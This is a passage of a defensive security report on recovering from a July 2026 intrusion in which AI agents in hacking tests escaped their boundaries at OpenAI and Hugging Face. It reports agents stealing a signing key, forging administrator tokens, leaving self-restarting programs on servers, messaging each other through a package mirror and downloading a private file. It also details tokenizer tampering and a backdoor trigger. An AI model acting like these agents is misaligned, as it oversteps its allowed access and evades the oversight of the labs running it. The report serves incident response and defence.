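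**Containment can also fail if copies of stolen secrets survive.** On 13 July agents stole the signing key that the rebuilt mirror used to issue access tokens. Six days later, agents running on a different model in a separate test found a copy of the key, along with what they needed to use it, in a part of the mirror's storage that anyone on the network could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again.

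Deleting the administrator accounts would not have stopped someone with the key from issuing new administrator tokens. A lab has to replace the key, which makes every copy useless, and search its shared storage for other secrets that the intruder left behind. Which credentials to replace first depends on what each one can create or unlock. The lab also has to protect its evidence files, since they may contain secrets that still work.

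Investigators can also stop at the first explanation that fits. When a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network on 27 June, the responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop it. The explanation was reasonable, since a hacking test does produce activity that looks like hacking. But it did not establish whether the agents were still within the test's boundaries, and they had gained administrator access to the mirror the day before.

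Decoys can make such alerts harder to dismiss. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and systems, which agents have trouble telling from real ones. No legitimate job has reason to use a fake credential, so any use of one is strong evidence of unauthorized activity.

The platform's early findings need the same caution. In late July, Lee wrote that Hugging Face said no user data had been taken. But according to Red Sky Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem described access to three partial datasets, and Hugging Face's own timeline put the number of customer datasets at five. A lab that closed its case after reading Lee's account could have missed a theft of its own data.

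## Replacing credentials and narrowing access

A lab that has contained a breach still has to replace every credential the intruder could have copied. Some credentials can create others, so the order matters. If the lab cancels tokens while the intruder still holds the key that signs them, the intruder can make more.

### How a token grants access

A service that receives a token has to determine whose it is and what it allows. Some services do this by looking the token up in a list of those they have issued. Deleting a token from the list cancels it at once. Hugging Face can cancel its user access tokens immediately.

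Other services issue signed tokens. A signed token usually contains an account name, permissions and an expiry time, followed by a signature the service computed from them with its signing key. Any server can check the signature without looking up the token in a list, which suits a large platform. But there may be no list entry to delete, so a signed token often works until it expires.

On Hugging Face, a program exchanges its access token for a time-limited storage token before reading or writing stored files. The storage token can't carry more rights than the access token, according to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*. In July, agents avoided that check by using a stolen signing key to forge a storage token. They downloaded the 731 MB private file with a forged token, and cancelling every token on the file owner's account probably wouldn't have stopped them.

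### The signing key stolen from OpenAI

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package mirror by design. OpenAI meant it for installing software, but agents also used it to message one another, which required no flaw in the mirror. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access by using the shared credential and a flaw in how the mirror renewed tokens.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. On 9 July, agents got the mirror to issue anonymous tokens that lasted a year, but their later attempts to gain administrator access failed. The signing key they stole on 13 July was far more dangerous because it let them issue administrator tokens themselves.

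The mirror still accepted that key on 19 July, when agents in a separate test used a copy of it to regain administrator access. Cancelling every existing token would not have blocked their access.

OpenAI traced the theft during the investigation that followed the 19 July alert, so it had no specific reason to replace the key sooner. Routinely replacing the key every few days might have made the stolen copy useless. A hardware security module, which signs on request but never releases its key, might also have helped. Agents running code on the mirror could still have requested signatures from the device on 13 July, but they could not have left the key behind for others to use.

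### Which credentials to replace first

Before replacing keys, responders have to remove the intruder from the machines that hold them, or the intruder can read the new keys too. Deleting a malicious program may not be enough. Trackr.live reports that at Hugging Face, agents started programs on eleven servers, and these programs restarted themselves after being deleted.

The lab can then work through its credentials in this order.

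| Order | What to replace | What a thief could do with it | What stops during replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signing keys, and access to the systems that manage logins or store secrets | Create or read other credentials | Everything that relies on the old keys |
| 2 | Administrator credentials and publishing tokens | Change permissions or alter releases | Releases and maintenance |
| 3 | Read-only tokens | Copy files | Private downloads |

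Deciding which credentials to replace first is useful because the list can be long. The 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included master keys for the package mirror, and a team replacing the secrets alphabetically could have reached those keys last.

The lab should depart from this order when it has a reason. If someone is misusing a token, responders should cancel it immediately, whatever its type. A read-only token that gives access to unreleased weights should also move up the list, because the lab can't take back a copied model.

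Replacing a signing key after a theft is more disruptive than replacing it on schedule. In a scheduled change, services can accept both keys until the old tokens expire, so users barely notice. After a theft, services have to reject the old key at once, which may log everyone out and stop every automated job.

A lab also depends on keys that only the platform can replace. By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked the credentials it knew were affected and begun replacing others as a precaution. A customer should ask whether the replacements include the platform's signing keys. If the customer issued new tokens while the intruder still had access, it should replace those too.

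### How often tokens leak

People often publish tokens by accident, so an intruder may not need to break in to get one. Techzine's *Hackers could edit popular LLMs through exposed API tokens on Hugging Face* reports that researchers at Lasso Security, a security company, found more than 1,500 exposed tokens in 2023. The tokens put at least 723 corporate accounts at risk, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Google. For 655 accounts, the tokens allowed changes to files. The researchers could have altered Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and they gained access to 10,000 private models.

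The 2024 breach of Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting applications, may have exposed tokens that users had stored in the settings for secrets. Hugging Face did not say how many users were affected. Techzine's *Hugging Face discovers potential breach in its Spaces platform* reports that the company revoked tokens found among the secrets and emailed their owners.

TechRadar lists several lasting changes that Hugging Face then made. The company removed organisation-wide tokens, which it said made activity easier to trace. It also started using a key management service for application secrets and expanded its search for leaked tokens. It planned to retire its broad read and write tokens once fine-grained tokens could do everything they did. More than two years later, its documentation still offers read, write and fine-grained tokens.

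Newer counts show that leaks remain common. In November 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, checked the firms on Forbes' list of 50 leading private AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on the code-hosting service GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies this figure to all 50, while SecurityWeek applies it only to those with a presence on GitHub. One company's leaked Hugging Face token gave access to about 1,000 private models, according to TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub*.

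GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the broadest count of leaked secrets, found 28.65 million new ones on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. About 1.28 million were for AI services, up 81%, although leaks of Hugging Face tokens held steady. GitGuardian's undated page *Hugging Face user access token* reports 114 of these leaks for every million code updates scanned. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits when people worry about leaks, but it also scans public GitHub on an unusual scale.

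Many owners do not cancel secrets after leaking them. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

In July 2026, an agent found 14 working write tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, two years after the company said it had improved its search for leaked tokens. A lab therefore can't rely on the platform to scan for leaked tokens.

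The lab also has to look for leaked secrets outside its code. GitGuardian found that 28% of leaks inside companies began in other tools, such as Slack and Jira. On machines hit by a malicious software package, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. The lab therefore has to cancel a leaked token, because deleting the copy that a scanner finds can leave others in place.

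Anyone who finds another person's Hugging Face token can cancel it too, by submitting it to a public revocation service that requires no login. The service gives the same response whether or not the token exists, so a thief can't use it to test stolen tokens.

### Giving each job only the access it needs

SANS Internet Storm Center argues that the use of AI in the July attack does not change the remedy, which is to grant few permissions, use short-lived credentials, and closely monitor accounts used by machines. But against intruders as fast as the AI agents in this attack, narrow permissions matter more than short-lived credentials. Some of the tokens that the agents obtained inside Hugging Face lasted 24 hours, but the agents used them immediately. They later gained administrator access to two clusters within a second. A shorter lifetime would still limit how long a stolen token is useful.

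**Each job should have its own identity.** If a download job and a publishing job share a token, the logs may not show which one the intruder used, and cancelling the token stops both. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application or use.

**Jobs that read should not be able to publish.** A job that downloads only public datasets may need no token at all. For publishing, Hugging Face introduced a method on 8 June 2026 that avoids stored tokens, according to its *Changelog* (2026). It relies on the lab's build system, the service that automatically runs the lab's scripts. The exchange has three steps:

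1. The build system issues a signed statement that identifies the job, including the code repository it came from.
2. Hugging Face checks the signature and compares the details with those the lab registered in advance.
3. If they match exactly, Hugging Face returns a token that can write to one repository for 60 minutes.

Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* recommends that the lab also register the branch (the version of the code) and the file that defines the job. A separate arrangement gives jobs a read-only token that lasts an hour. The token can open gated repositories, whose owners approve each reader, but not private ones.

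Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation says the same approach avoids sharing long-lived and possibly powerful tokens with outside systems. PyPI, the main public source of Python software, issues temporary tokens that expire after 15 minutes, a quarter of Hugging Face's limit, according to PyPI's *Publishing to PyPI with a Trusted Publisher*.

This arrangement makes the build system as sensitive as a publishing token, because anyone who can start the approved job can get a token through it. PyPI's *Security model* therefore advises projects to guard access to the job as carefully as a token. A lab should also check its list of approved publishers after a breach. On Hugging Face, anyone with write access to a repository can manage that list, and an entry added by an intruder could remain after the lab replaces every token.

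**Two people should approve each release.** An intruder who controls one employee's account then can't publish alone. Hugging Face does not appear to offer such a rule for releases, so the lab has to enforce it in the build system. It can configure Hugging Face to accept uploads only from a protected branch, require a second person to approve every change to that branch, and remove direct write access from staff. The second person should compare the files due for release with the known-good copy, because a description of the change would not reveal a substituted file.

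The same person must not control both approvals for a change. If one administrator can switch off the two-approval rule or approve a change from two accounts, an attacker who steals that administrator's credentials can bypass the rule.

**The most powerful keys, those that sign tokens and model files, should stay in hardware.** Staff with administrator or release rights can also log in with hardware security keys, so that a thief can't get in with only a copied password. Hardware does not protect a session that is already open, so the lab still needs the second approval.

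### What Hugging Face offers at each account tier

The free tier covers more of this design than a lab might expect, but central control requires a paid plan. Hugging Face says in its upgrade guide that members of free organisations join with personal accounts and everyone has access to everything.

| Control | What Hugging Face offers | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| One identity per job | Separate tokens | Any |
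| One identity per job | Service accounts owned by the organisation | Enterprise |
| Narrow scope | Fine-grained tokens | Any |
| Narrow scope | A rule that blocks broad read and write tokens | Team or Enterprise |
| Short life and separate publishing | Hour-long tokens for approved jobs | No paid tier specified |
| Short-lived tokens for members | Issued by the lab's own systems | Enterprise |
| Two-person release approval | None found | The lab's build system |
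| Hardware keys for staff logins | Available through the lab's own login system | Team or Enterprise |
| Cancelling leaked tokens | Public revocation service | Any |
| Cutting off one member's token | Administrator revocation | Enterprise |

The lab chooses how much access a fine-grained token grants. On 14 July, the day after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face added ready-made settings for these tokens, ranging from read-only to full access, according to its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026). A rule that permits only fine-grained tokens would therefore not necessarily stop someone from creating one with full access.

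On a Team or Enterprise plan, administrators can require approval for each fine-grained token that can access the organisation's files. But administrators' own tokens are approved automatically, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, so the lab should have few administrators and review their tokens separately.

The approval rule could also help in an emergency. A Team organisation can't revoke members' tokens individually, but it can switch on the rule, which blocks all broad tokens and any fine-grained token without approval, apart from those created by administrators. An Enterprise organisation can revoke a single token, but this removes only the token's access to that organisation. To make a leaked token useless everywhere, the lab has to use the public revocation service.

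A lab can connect Hugging Face to its own login system and require staff to use hardware keys there. According to Hugging Face's *Single Sign-On (SSO)*, this adds a check on top of the Hugging Face login on Team and Enterprise plans and replaces that login on Enterprise Plus. It is less clear whether Hugging Face's own login page supports hardware keys. In *Passkey authentication*, forum user juhoinkinen (2025) was still seeking an answer about passkeys in December 2025.

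### Comparing a shared token with hour-long tokens

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, has grown to 20 repositories and eight automated jobs. All eight jobs share one write token, which Alder replaces once a year. An intruder copies the token from one of the machines 60 days after Alder issued it.

The token works on 20 repositories and has 305 days (7,320 hours) left. That is 146,400 repository-hours, a rough measure of exposure. A one-hour token for a single repository has at most one repository-hour.

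The comparison changes if Alder removes the intruder after three days, or if the intruder stays on the machine and copies a new token every night.

| | Shared year-long token | Hour-long token for one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories at risk | 20 | 1 |
| Exposure if nobody notices one theft | 146,400 repository-hours | At most 1 |
| Exposure if the intruder stays for three nightly runs | 1,440 repository-hours over three days | At most 3 |
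| Jobs that stop when Alder cancels the token | 8 | 1 |

The first ratio overstates the benefit, because most intruders do not need 305 days. An hour is enough to replace a chat template or copy an evaluation set. But even a fast intruder can alter only one repository with the narrow token, so Alder has to check one set of files instead of 20.

The calculation also assumes that the intruder controls only the machine running the job. An intruder who controls the build system could start several approved jobs and collect a token for each. Alder's main protection would then be its rule that two people must approve a release, provided the intruder can't change that rule too.

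### Broken jobs, slower research and emergency accounts

Narrower access causes more failures at first. Some jobs turn out to rely on permissions that nobody wrote down, and they stop when the lab removes the shared token. Hugging Face does not renew its hour-long publishing tokens, so a training run that uploads checkpoints for several days has to request a new token whenever the old one expires. In normal times, a lab can give each job its new token and cancel the old one once it sees that nothing uses it. After a theft, the lab has to cancel the old token without waiting, which is another reason to make the change in advance.

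Research also slows down when people have to wait for permission. A new token can't open the files of an organisation with approval rules until an administrator has reviewed it, and a release has to wait for a second person. If every small experiment needs the same approval, staff will be tempted to share a token that already works. The lab can reduce that temptation by giving researchers quick access to low-risk repositories and keeping the slower checks for publishing and sensitive files.

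Staff can avoid repeated logins without using a permanent token. Command-line logins to Hugging Face now go through the browser by default and save a token that expires. Hugging Face explains that the software renews this token automatically while the person keeps using it. A lab still has to cancel the token if someone compromises the laptop.

A lab also needs a way to access its systems when its login system fails or an intruder controls it. Many organisations keep an emergency administrator account for this purpose. Such an account isn't subject to the usual checks and goes unused for long periods, so anyone who finds a forgotten copy of its password could bypass the lab's other safeguards. The lab should keep the account's credentials offline, require two people to retrieve them, and alert the incident lead whenever anyone logs in with them. It should test the account regularly and replace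 the credentials after every use, including tests.

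## Checking that model files are authentic and safe to load

Replacing credentials keeps an intruder from coming back, but the intruder may have already tampered with model files. A lab has to check both the releases it published and the models it downloaded, using the same procedure for both. The lab runs nothing that came with a model until the last step, so a malicious file has little chance to do harm during the earlier checks.

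| Step | What the lab does | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the hash of every file with a list kept off the platform | Changes made before anyone wrote the list |
| 2 | Verifies the signature and the provenance record, a signed statement of what a file was made from, by which process and when | Changes made before signing; a thief who can sign as the publisher |
| 3 | Inspects the files for code that runs on loading | Code that scanners don't recognise; harmful settings that aren't code |
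| 4 | Loads the model in a sandbox | Code or behaviour that stays hidden during the test |

If a file fails any step, the lab should stop there and keep the file as evidence. Some outside models come with neither a hash list nor a signature. The lab can record its own hashes when it first downloads such a model, but these will reveal only later changes, so the lab has to rely more on inspection and the sandbox.

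### Comparing hashes

A program computes a hash by reading a whole file and reducing it to a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. It has about 10^77 possible values, so in practice a changed file will get a different one.

Suppose Alder, the invented lab, stores a 1 TB checkpoint as 200 separate files, called shards, of 5 GB each. A machine that reads and hashes 2 GB a second can check them all in 1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. An intruder has changed one byte in shard 137. The shard is still the same size, but its hash is completely different from the one on Alder's list, while the other 199 hashes match. Alder replaces the shard from its known-good copy and checks the replacement in two and a half seconds.

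At that speed, Alder has no reason to check only a sample. If it hashed ten shards chosen at random, it would have a 5% chance of including the altered one. Splitting the work among four machines would cut the time to about two minutes, if Alder's storage can supply the data that fast.

The list has to cover the small files as well as the weights, and Alder should fail the check if any file isn't on the list. Otherwise, an intruder could leave every original file untouched and add a new one that the software loads. Nvidia likewise advises that strict verification of the skills it signs for AI agents (folders of instructions and other files) should fail if anyone adds unsigned files after signing.

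Anyone who can replace a model on the platform can usually also replace a hash list stored beside it, and the altered files will then match the altered list. Hashes that the platform displays have the same weakness, although they can reveal a damaged download. Alder therefore keeps its list in storage that none of its publishing accounts can change.

### Signing the list

People outside Alder can't see that storage, but they can use a digital signature to check whether a hash list is genuine. The publisher signs the list with a private key, which it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact list. If an intruder changes a single hash, the signature no longer matches, and the intruder can't make a new one without the private key.

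The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes how one signed list can cover the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to alter or repackage the model. They can sign with their company's certificates, with a plain key or through Sigstore, a free signing service. The format does not yet have standard fields for details such as training data and hardware, but OpenSSF is developing these fields with another industry group.

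To verify a model, the tool hashes the files again, compares the results with the signed list and checks the signature. It also has to check who signed, because anyone can sign a model and a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* specifies the account name or certificate fingerprints that users should look for when verifying Granite models.

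The main signing tool reached version 1.0 in April 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labeled "alpha", meaning its developers consider it an early version. IBM likewise calls model signing experimental and warns of changes that could break existing setups. A lab that builds the tool into its release process should also pin the tool's version.

### How Sigstore and its public log work

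A private key that a publisher uses for years is an attractive thing to steal, as the theft of OpenAI's signing key showed. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to a login:

1. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated job can log in with its own identity.
2. The signing tool creates a temporary key that exists only in memory.
3. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that connects the key with the signer's identity.
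4. The tool signs the model's hash list and enters the signature in a public log with the time.

The key no longer exists after that, so an intruder who arrives later cannot steal it. An intruder who takes over the login itself can still sign, and the log helps in that case.

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without being detected. The log's software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until a single value remains, which the operator signs. Changing an old entry would change the final value, and anyone who had kept an earlier signed value could prove it. To confirm that a signature is in a log of a million entries, a user needs only about 20 hashes to work up from the entry to the signed value.

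If an intruder takes over Alder's publishing account and signs an altered model, users' tools will reject the signature unless it is in the log, where Alder can see it. This protects Alder only if someone is monitoring the log. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that misbehaviour by Sigstore's own services might go undetected if nobody outside Sigstore monitors the logs, and it makes publishers responsible for checking for certificates issued in their names.

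*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a monitoring tool that notifies publishers of new signatures connected with their software. The company has been preparing the tool for general use. After a breach, a lab that uses Sigstore should search Sigstore's transparency log for every signature under the lab's identities and check that each one matches a release it intended.

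Sigstore has since redesigned the log. *Rekor v2 GA*, its announcement of the new version, advises publishers to store the model together with the proof that its signature is in the log, so that users don't have to request the proof. The old log is still running, and Sigstore promises a year's notice before closing it to new entries. Older tools can't verify entries in the new log, so a lab should update its verification tools before it starts recording signatures there.

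### What a provenance record adds

A signature identifies a file's publisher but doesn't necessarily show how the file was made. The usual standard for showing how software was made is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Its *Build* levels describe how much a user can trust the record of a build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished program.

| Build level | What the publisher provides | What it protects against |
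|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the file was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes; an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service produces and signs | Changes after the build |
| 3 | A record from a hardened service, where jobs can't influence one another or reach the signing key | Changes during the build as well |

SLSA was not designed around AI training, which can take weeks and use enormous amounts of data. At many labs, the closest thing to a build is the job that converts a finished checkpoint into the files for release. Alder's record for that job would include the checkpoint's hash, the version of the conversion code and the build system that ran it.

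Such a record would expose a release made with a stolen token. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a software company. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to Codecov's storage, and users downloaded it directly from there. A provenance record would have shown that the file had not come from the expected source and process. Similarly, someone who stole Alder's write token for Hugging Face could upload files but could not get a matching record from Alder's build system.

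A provenance record describes one file and doesn't show whether the inputs used to make it are trustworthy. If Alder fine-tunes an outside model, its release can meet SLSA level 3 even if nobody verified the original model. Alder would need a separate record for that model. SLSA also doesn't protect users from a malicious publisher.

The current version of SLSA is 1.2, released in November 2025. It adds levels for source code, covering how people write, review and manage it. Levels for build environments and for dependencies (the outside components that software relies on) are still in development.

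A harmful model can still have a perfect record and signature. Nvidia signs its models just before publishing them, so a model that an intruder had already altered would still get a valid signature, which would prove only where the model came from. Google (2025) bases its assurance about signed models on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### Which companies sign their models

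Nvidia has the broadest commitment, signing every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog with the OpenSSF format, according to *Model Signature Verification*. It has done so since July 2025, according to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*. IBM signs its Granite language models, using a certificate for version 5.0 onwards and Sigstore for version 4.2 and earlier. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, gives customers instructions for verifying a signed container image of a Granite model. Google was experimenting with the OpenSSF format in 2025 for Kaggle, its data science platform, according to HiddenLayer, an AI security company that helped develop the format.

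Nvidia's commitment covers its own catalogue, NGC, but many people get its models from Hugging Face. The signature is a separate file, so a lab could in principle use one from NGC to check a copy from elsewhere, if both folders contain exactly the same files.

Signing is further along for ordinary software. PyPI adopted Sigstore in November 2024, and its Java counterpart, Maven Central, in January 2025. In *Tampered Tokenizers*, Holmes (2026), of the security consultancy ControlPlane, argues that the signing tools for models are ready but not consistently adopted. That is hard to reconcile with the alpha label and IBM's warning, but two large publishers already use the tools on real releases.

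Signatures are useless if nobody checks them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 public projects that used models flagged as unsafe by a scanner. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included code that verified where a model came from. These projects may be less careful than most, since they all used flagged models.

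### Why a familiar name is not enough

Even if a lab verifies a file correctly, the file may come from the wrong publisher. Unit 42 showed this by taking over the names of deleted accounts.

The danger depends partly on how the original account disappeared. If the owner deleted it without moving its models, downloads start to fail, which gives users a chance to notice. If the owner first transferred the models to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. Downloads keep working after the owner deletes the old account, so users have no reason to update the name. When a stranger registers the old name, the redirection ends and users receive the stranger's files without interruption.

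Unit 42 also found reusable names on Kaggle, which lists thousands of models from Hugging Face. A lab should search source code for model names, including in places reviewers tend to skip, such as default settings, comments and example notebooks. For each name, it should confirm that the author's account still exists and check whether the platform is redirecting the name.

The main technical protection is pinning, which means requesting a file by its exact hash or revision rather than by a name that can be redirected. On Hugging Face, a user can pin a model to one commit, a recorded state of the repository. A stranger who registers the same name would not have that commit, so the download should fail. The lab still relies on the platform to return the right files for a pinned request, so it should also check the hashes of the files it receives. Labs need to pin internal files and images too,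 because these can also be replaced, as agents did with a container image at OpenAI.

Pinning doesn't help someone who chose the wrong repository. On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model. Its description copied the original almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program from the folder. On Windows, the program installed malware that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

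HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours and reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two formulaic patterns. The download count is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims. It is even weaker evidence that a repository is genuine, since an attacker can fake popularity within hours.

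The attacker gave the malicious part of the program a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity. A lab should use only checking tools that it obtained separately from the model.

HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious program in six repositories under another account. The account had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer found the fake OpenAI model, under names based on well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Hugging Face removed that fake OpenAI model after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the program on Windows to wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every credential that was stored on it.

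A signature check that required OpenAI's identity would have rejected the fake, but this works only for publishers that sign their releases. For other publishers, a missing signature isn't suspicious, so the lab has to find the repository through a link on the publisher's own website and record the full account name and revision for later downloads.

### File formats and code that runs on loading

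Many older models store their weights with pickle, a Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so loading the file runs any code an attacker put there. Safetensors avoids this by storing the weights as plain numbers, with a short index of their names, shapes and positions.

| File | Can it run code on loading? | What can still go wrong |
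|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based weights | Yes | An attacker can run code and alter the weights |
| Safetensors weights | No, by design | Someone may have altered the weights |
| Python files in the repository | Yes, if the user permits it | The code can do whatever the user's account can do |
| Configuration | Not normally, but researchers have found exceptions | It can make the software load different code |
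| Tokenizer and chat template | Not normally | They can change what the model reads or writes |

Safetensors protects the machine that loads the model but not the model itself, because a file with altered weights loads as smoothly as the original.

It also doesn't protect against Python files elsewhere in the repository. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, users allow these files to run by turning on a setting called "trust remote code". *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) notes that this code runs with full system privileges. Nguyen and colleagues found developers who had turned the setting on in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model.

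A lab should leave the setting off by default. If a model can't run without its own code, someone should read that code, copy it to the lab's storage with the weights and pin both. That way, an update to the repository can't introduce new code without another review.

Pickle is still common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reported that only 6.6% of the Hugging Face models that had weights used safetensors. This is surprisingly low for a format that became the default in 2023, and may depend on how the study identified formats. A lab can convert pickle weights to safetensors inside a sandbox. Conversion changes the files' hashes, so the publisher's signature no longer matches, and the lab has to verify the originals before converting them and sign the converted files itself.

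### What scanners find and miss

Scanners check a model's files for known signs of danger. Protect AI, a security company whose results appear on Hugging Face, had run 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. In January 2026 its database listed 16,977 models with suspected threats, at most about 1.2% of the repositories it had scanned. The threats included code that runs when the model is loaded, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

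Nguyen and colleagues traced where those models had ended up.

| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |
| Starting points for other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |

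Not all of this use is dangerous. The most frequently mentioned model is one of Hugging Face's own test files, which developers mainly use in automated tests. The most common model outside testing, a small text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, is more worrying. A scanner had flagged it for code that could run when the model is loaded, yet it appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications. People had also fine-tuned it into 24 other models, of which only four had moved to safetensors and most had not been scanned. A warning on the original model's page does not protect people who download these fine-tuned versions.

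Scanners also miss threats. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which disguised pickle files got past existing tools, including PickleScan, a widely used scanner. Holmes reports that, according to HiddenLayer, no publicly available scanner in May 2026 could detect changes to tokenizers. Protect AI's totals can't show how many malicious models it missed, because a model that evades the scanner never enters the database.

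A scanner warning is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a clean result is much weaker evidence and should never replace comparing the file with a known-good copy.

### Tokenizers, templates and configuration files

Some of the most effective tampering involves no malicious code and leaves the weights unchanged. The tokenizer converts the model's output into text, so anyone who edits the tokenizer can change that text after the model has produced its output.

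Divyanshu (2026) demonstrated this for HiddenLayer in *Tokenizer Tampering* by changing a single entry in a tokenizer file. In one test, the change sent web requests through an attacker's server. In another, it replaced a harmless command with one that deleted a file of secrets. In a third, it added a hidden request whenever the model used a software tool, and the attacker received the machine's passwords and keys while the user's own request finished normally.

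The method works with safetensors and with two other common formats, ONNX and GGUF. It also survives fine-tuning, because further training doesn't normally rebuild the tokenizer's vocabulary. If a lab starts from a model with an altered tokenizer, every model it derives will probably inherit the change.

An intruder can also alter a model's input by editing its tokenizer. In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, Nvidia's security testers describe editing one so that the model received "allow" when the user had written "deny". A log of the text alone would show "deny" and a baffling response, so Nvidia recommends recording the tokens as well.

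Fogel and colleagues showed that chat templates carry the same risk. Nguyen and colleagues mention research on malicious configuration files that run code when loaded, even though the model file is unchanged.

These files are small and mostly plain text, so a lab can compare them line by line with a known-good copy in seconds. For an outside model, it can often compare the tokenizer with the base model's, because hundreds of derived models may share the same one. Any difference needs an explanation. A publisher may have added a few tokens for a new chat format, but has little reason to change the entry for an ordinary word. Two words that map to the same token are also worth checking, since each token should normally stand for one piece of text.

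### Loading the model in a sandbox

The software that loads models can also have flaws. On 5 June 2026, Underhill reported in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that a flaw let malicious AI models run code. A lab should keep its loading software up to date and still load every new or suspect model in a sandbox first, whatever its format.

The sandbox should have no internet access, no real credentials and no connection to the lab's shared storage. An attacker who uses a model to take over the machine, as Unit 42 did on the two cloud services, then has little to use. The lab should also look for indirect routes out, such as the package mirror in OpenAI's test environment.

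While the model loads, the lab records any attempt to contact another machine, start a new program or change files outside the model's folder. Loading an ordinary model rarely requires any of these, apart from temporary files that the loading software creates. The lab then runs some everyday requests, including ones that use software tools, and compares the exact tokens with the text and commands decoded from them. The tools should be harmless stand-ins that only record what they receive, so that an altered tokenizer can't trigger real actions.

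A test that finds nothing suspicious doesn't prove that the model is safe. The malware in the fake OpenAI repository checked whether it was running in a sandbox or a virtual machine, and a backdoor in the model may respond only to a phrase that testers don't try.

Once a model has passed, the lab should copy the tested files to its own storage, record their hashes and have its services load only those copies. Nvidia recommends checking integrity again when the model runs, because someone could alter a saved tokenizer after the lab tested it. A full check of Alder's 1 TB checkpoint would add more than eight minutes to every start. Alder could instead hash the small files at each start, which takes a fraction of a second, and hash the weights whenever it copies them to a new machine and regularly after that.

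## Testing for altered weights and poisoned training data

Comparing hashes works only if the lab has a trustworthy original. It may not have one if the model came from an outside publisher or the intruder also reached the backups. Comparing hashes also can't detect a change made before anyone computed a hash. If an intruder adds harmful examples to a training dataset, the lab will train on them, then hash and sign the resulting checkpoint, and every later comparison will match. In all these cases, the lab has to test the model directly.

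Ordinary tests will usually reveal a change that makes a model worse across the board. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come first, it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Without those words, it is right about 88% of the time, the same as before the backdoor was added.

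### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An intruder who can write to a lab's storage can change a checkpoint directly, by editing its weights or by training it further elsewhere and putting it back. An attacker without access to a checkpoint can still use data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in data the lab collects from a hosting platform, the public web or an outside supplier. The lab's own training can then turn those examples into a backdoor.

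Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware. These backdoors contain no code, so malware scanners can't detect them.

Changing the weights directly creates a jump between two checkpoints that the logged training steps don't account for. Poisoning leaves harmful examples in the dataset, where investigators can look for them if the lab kept an exact copy of the data it trained on.

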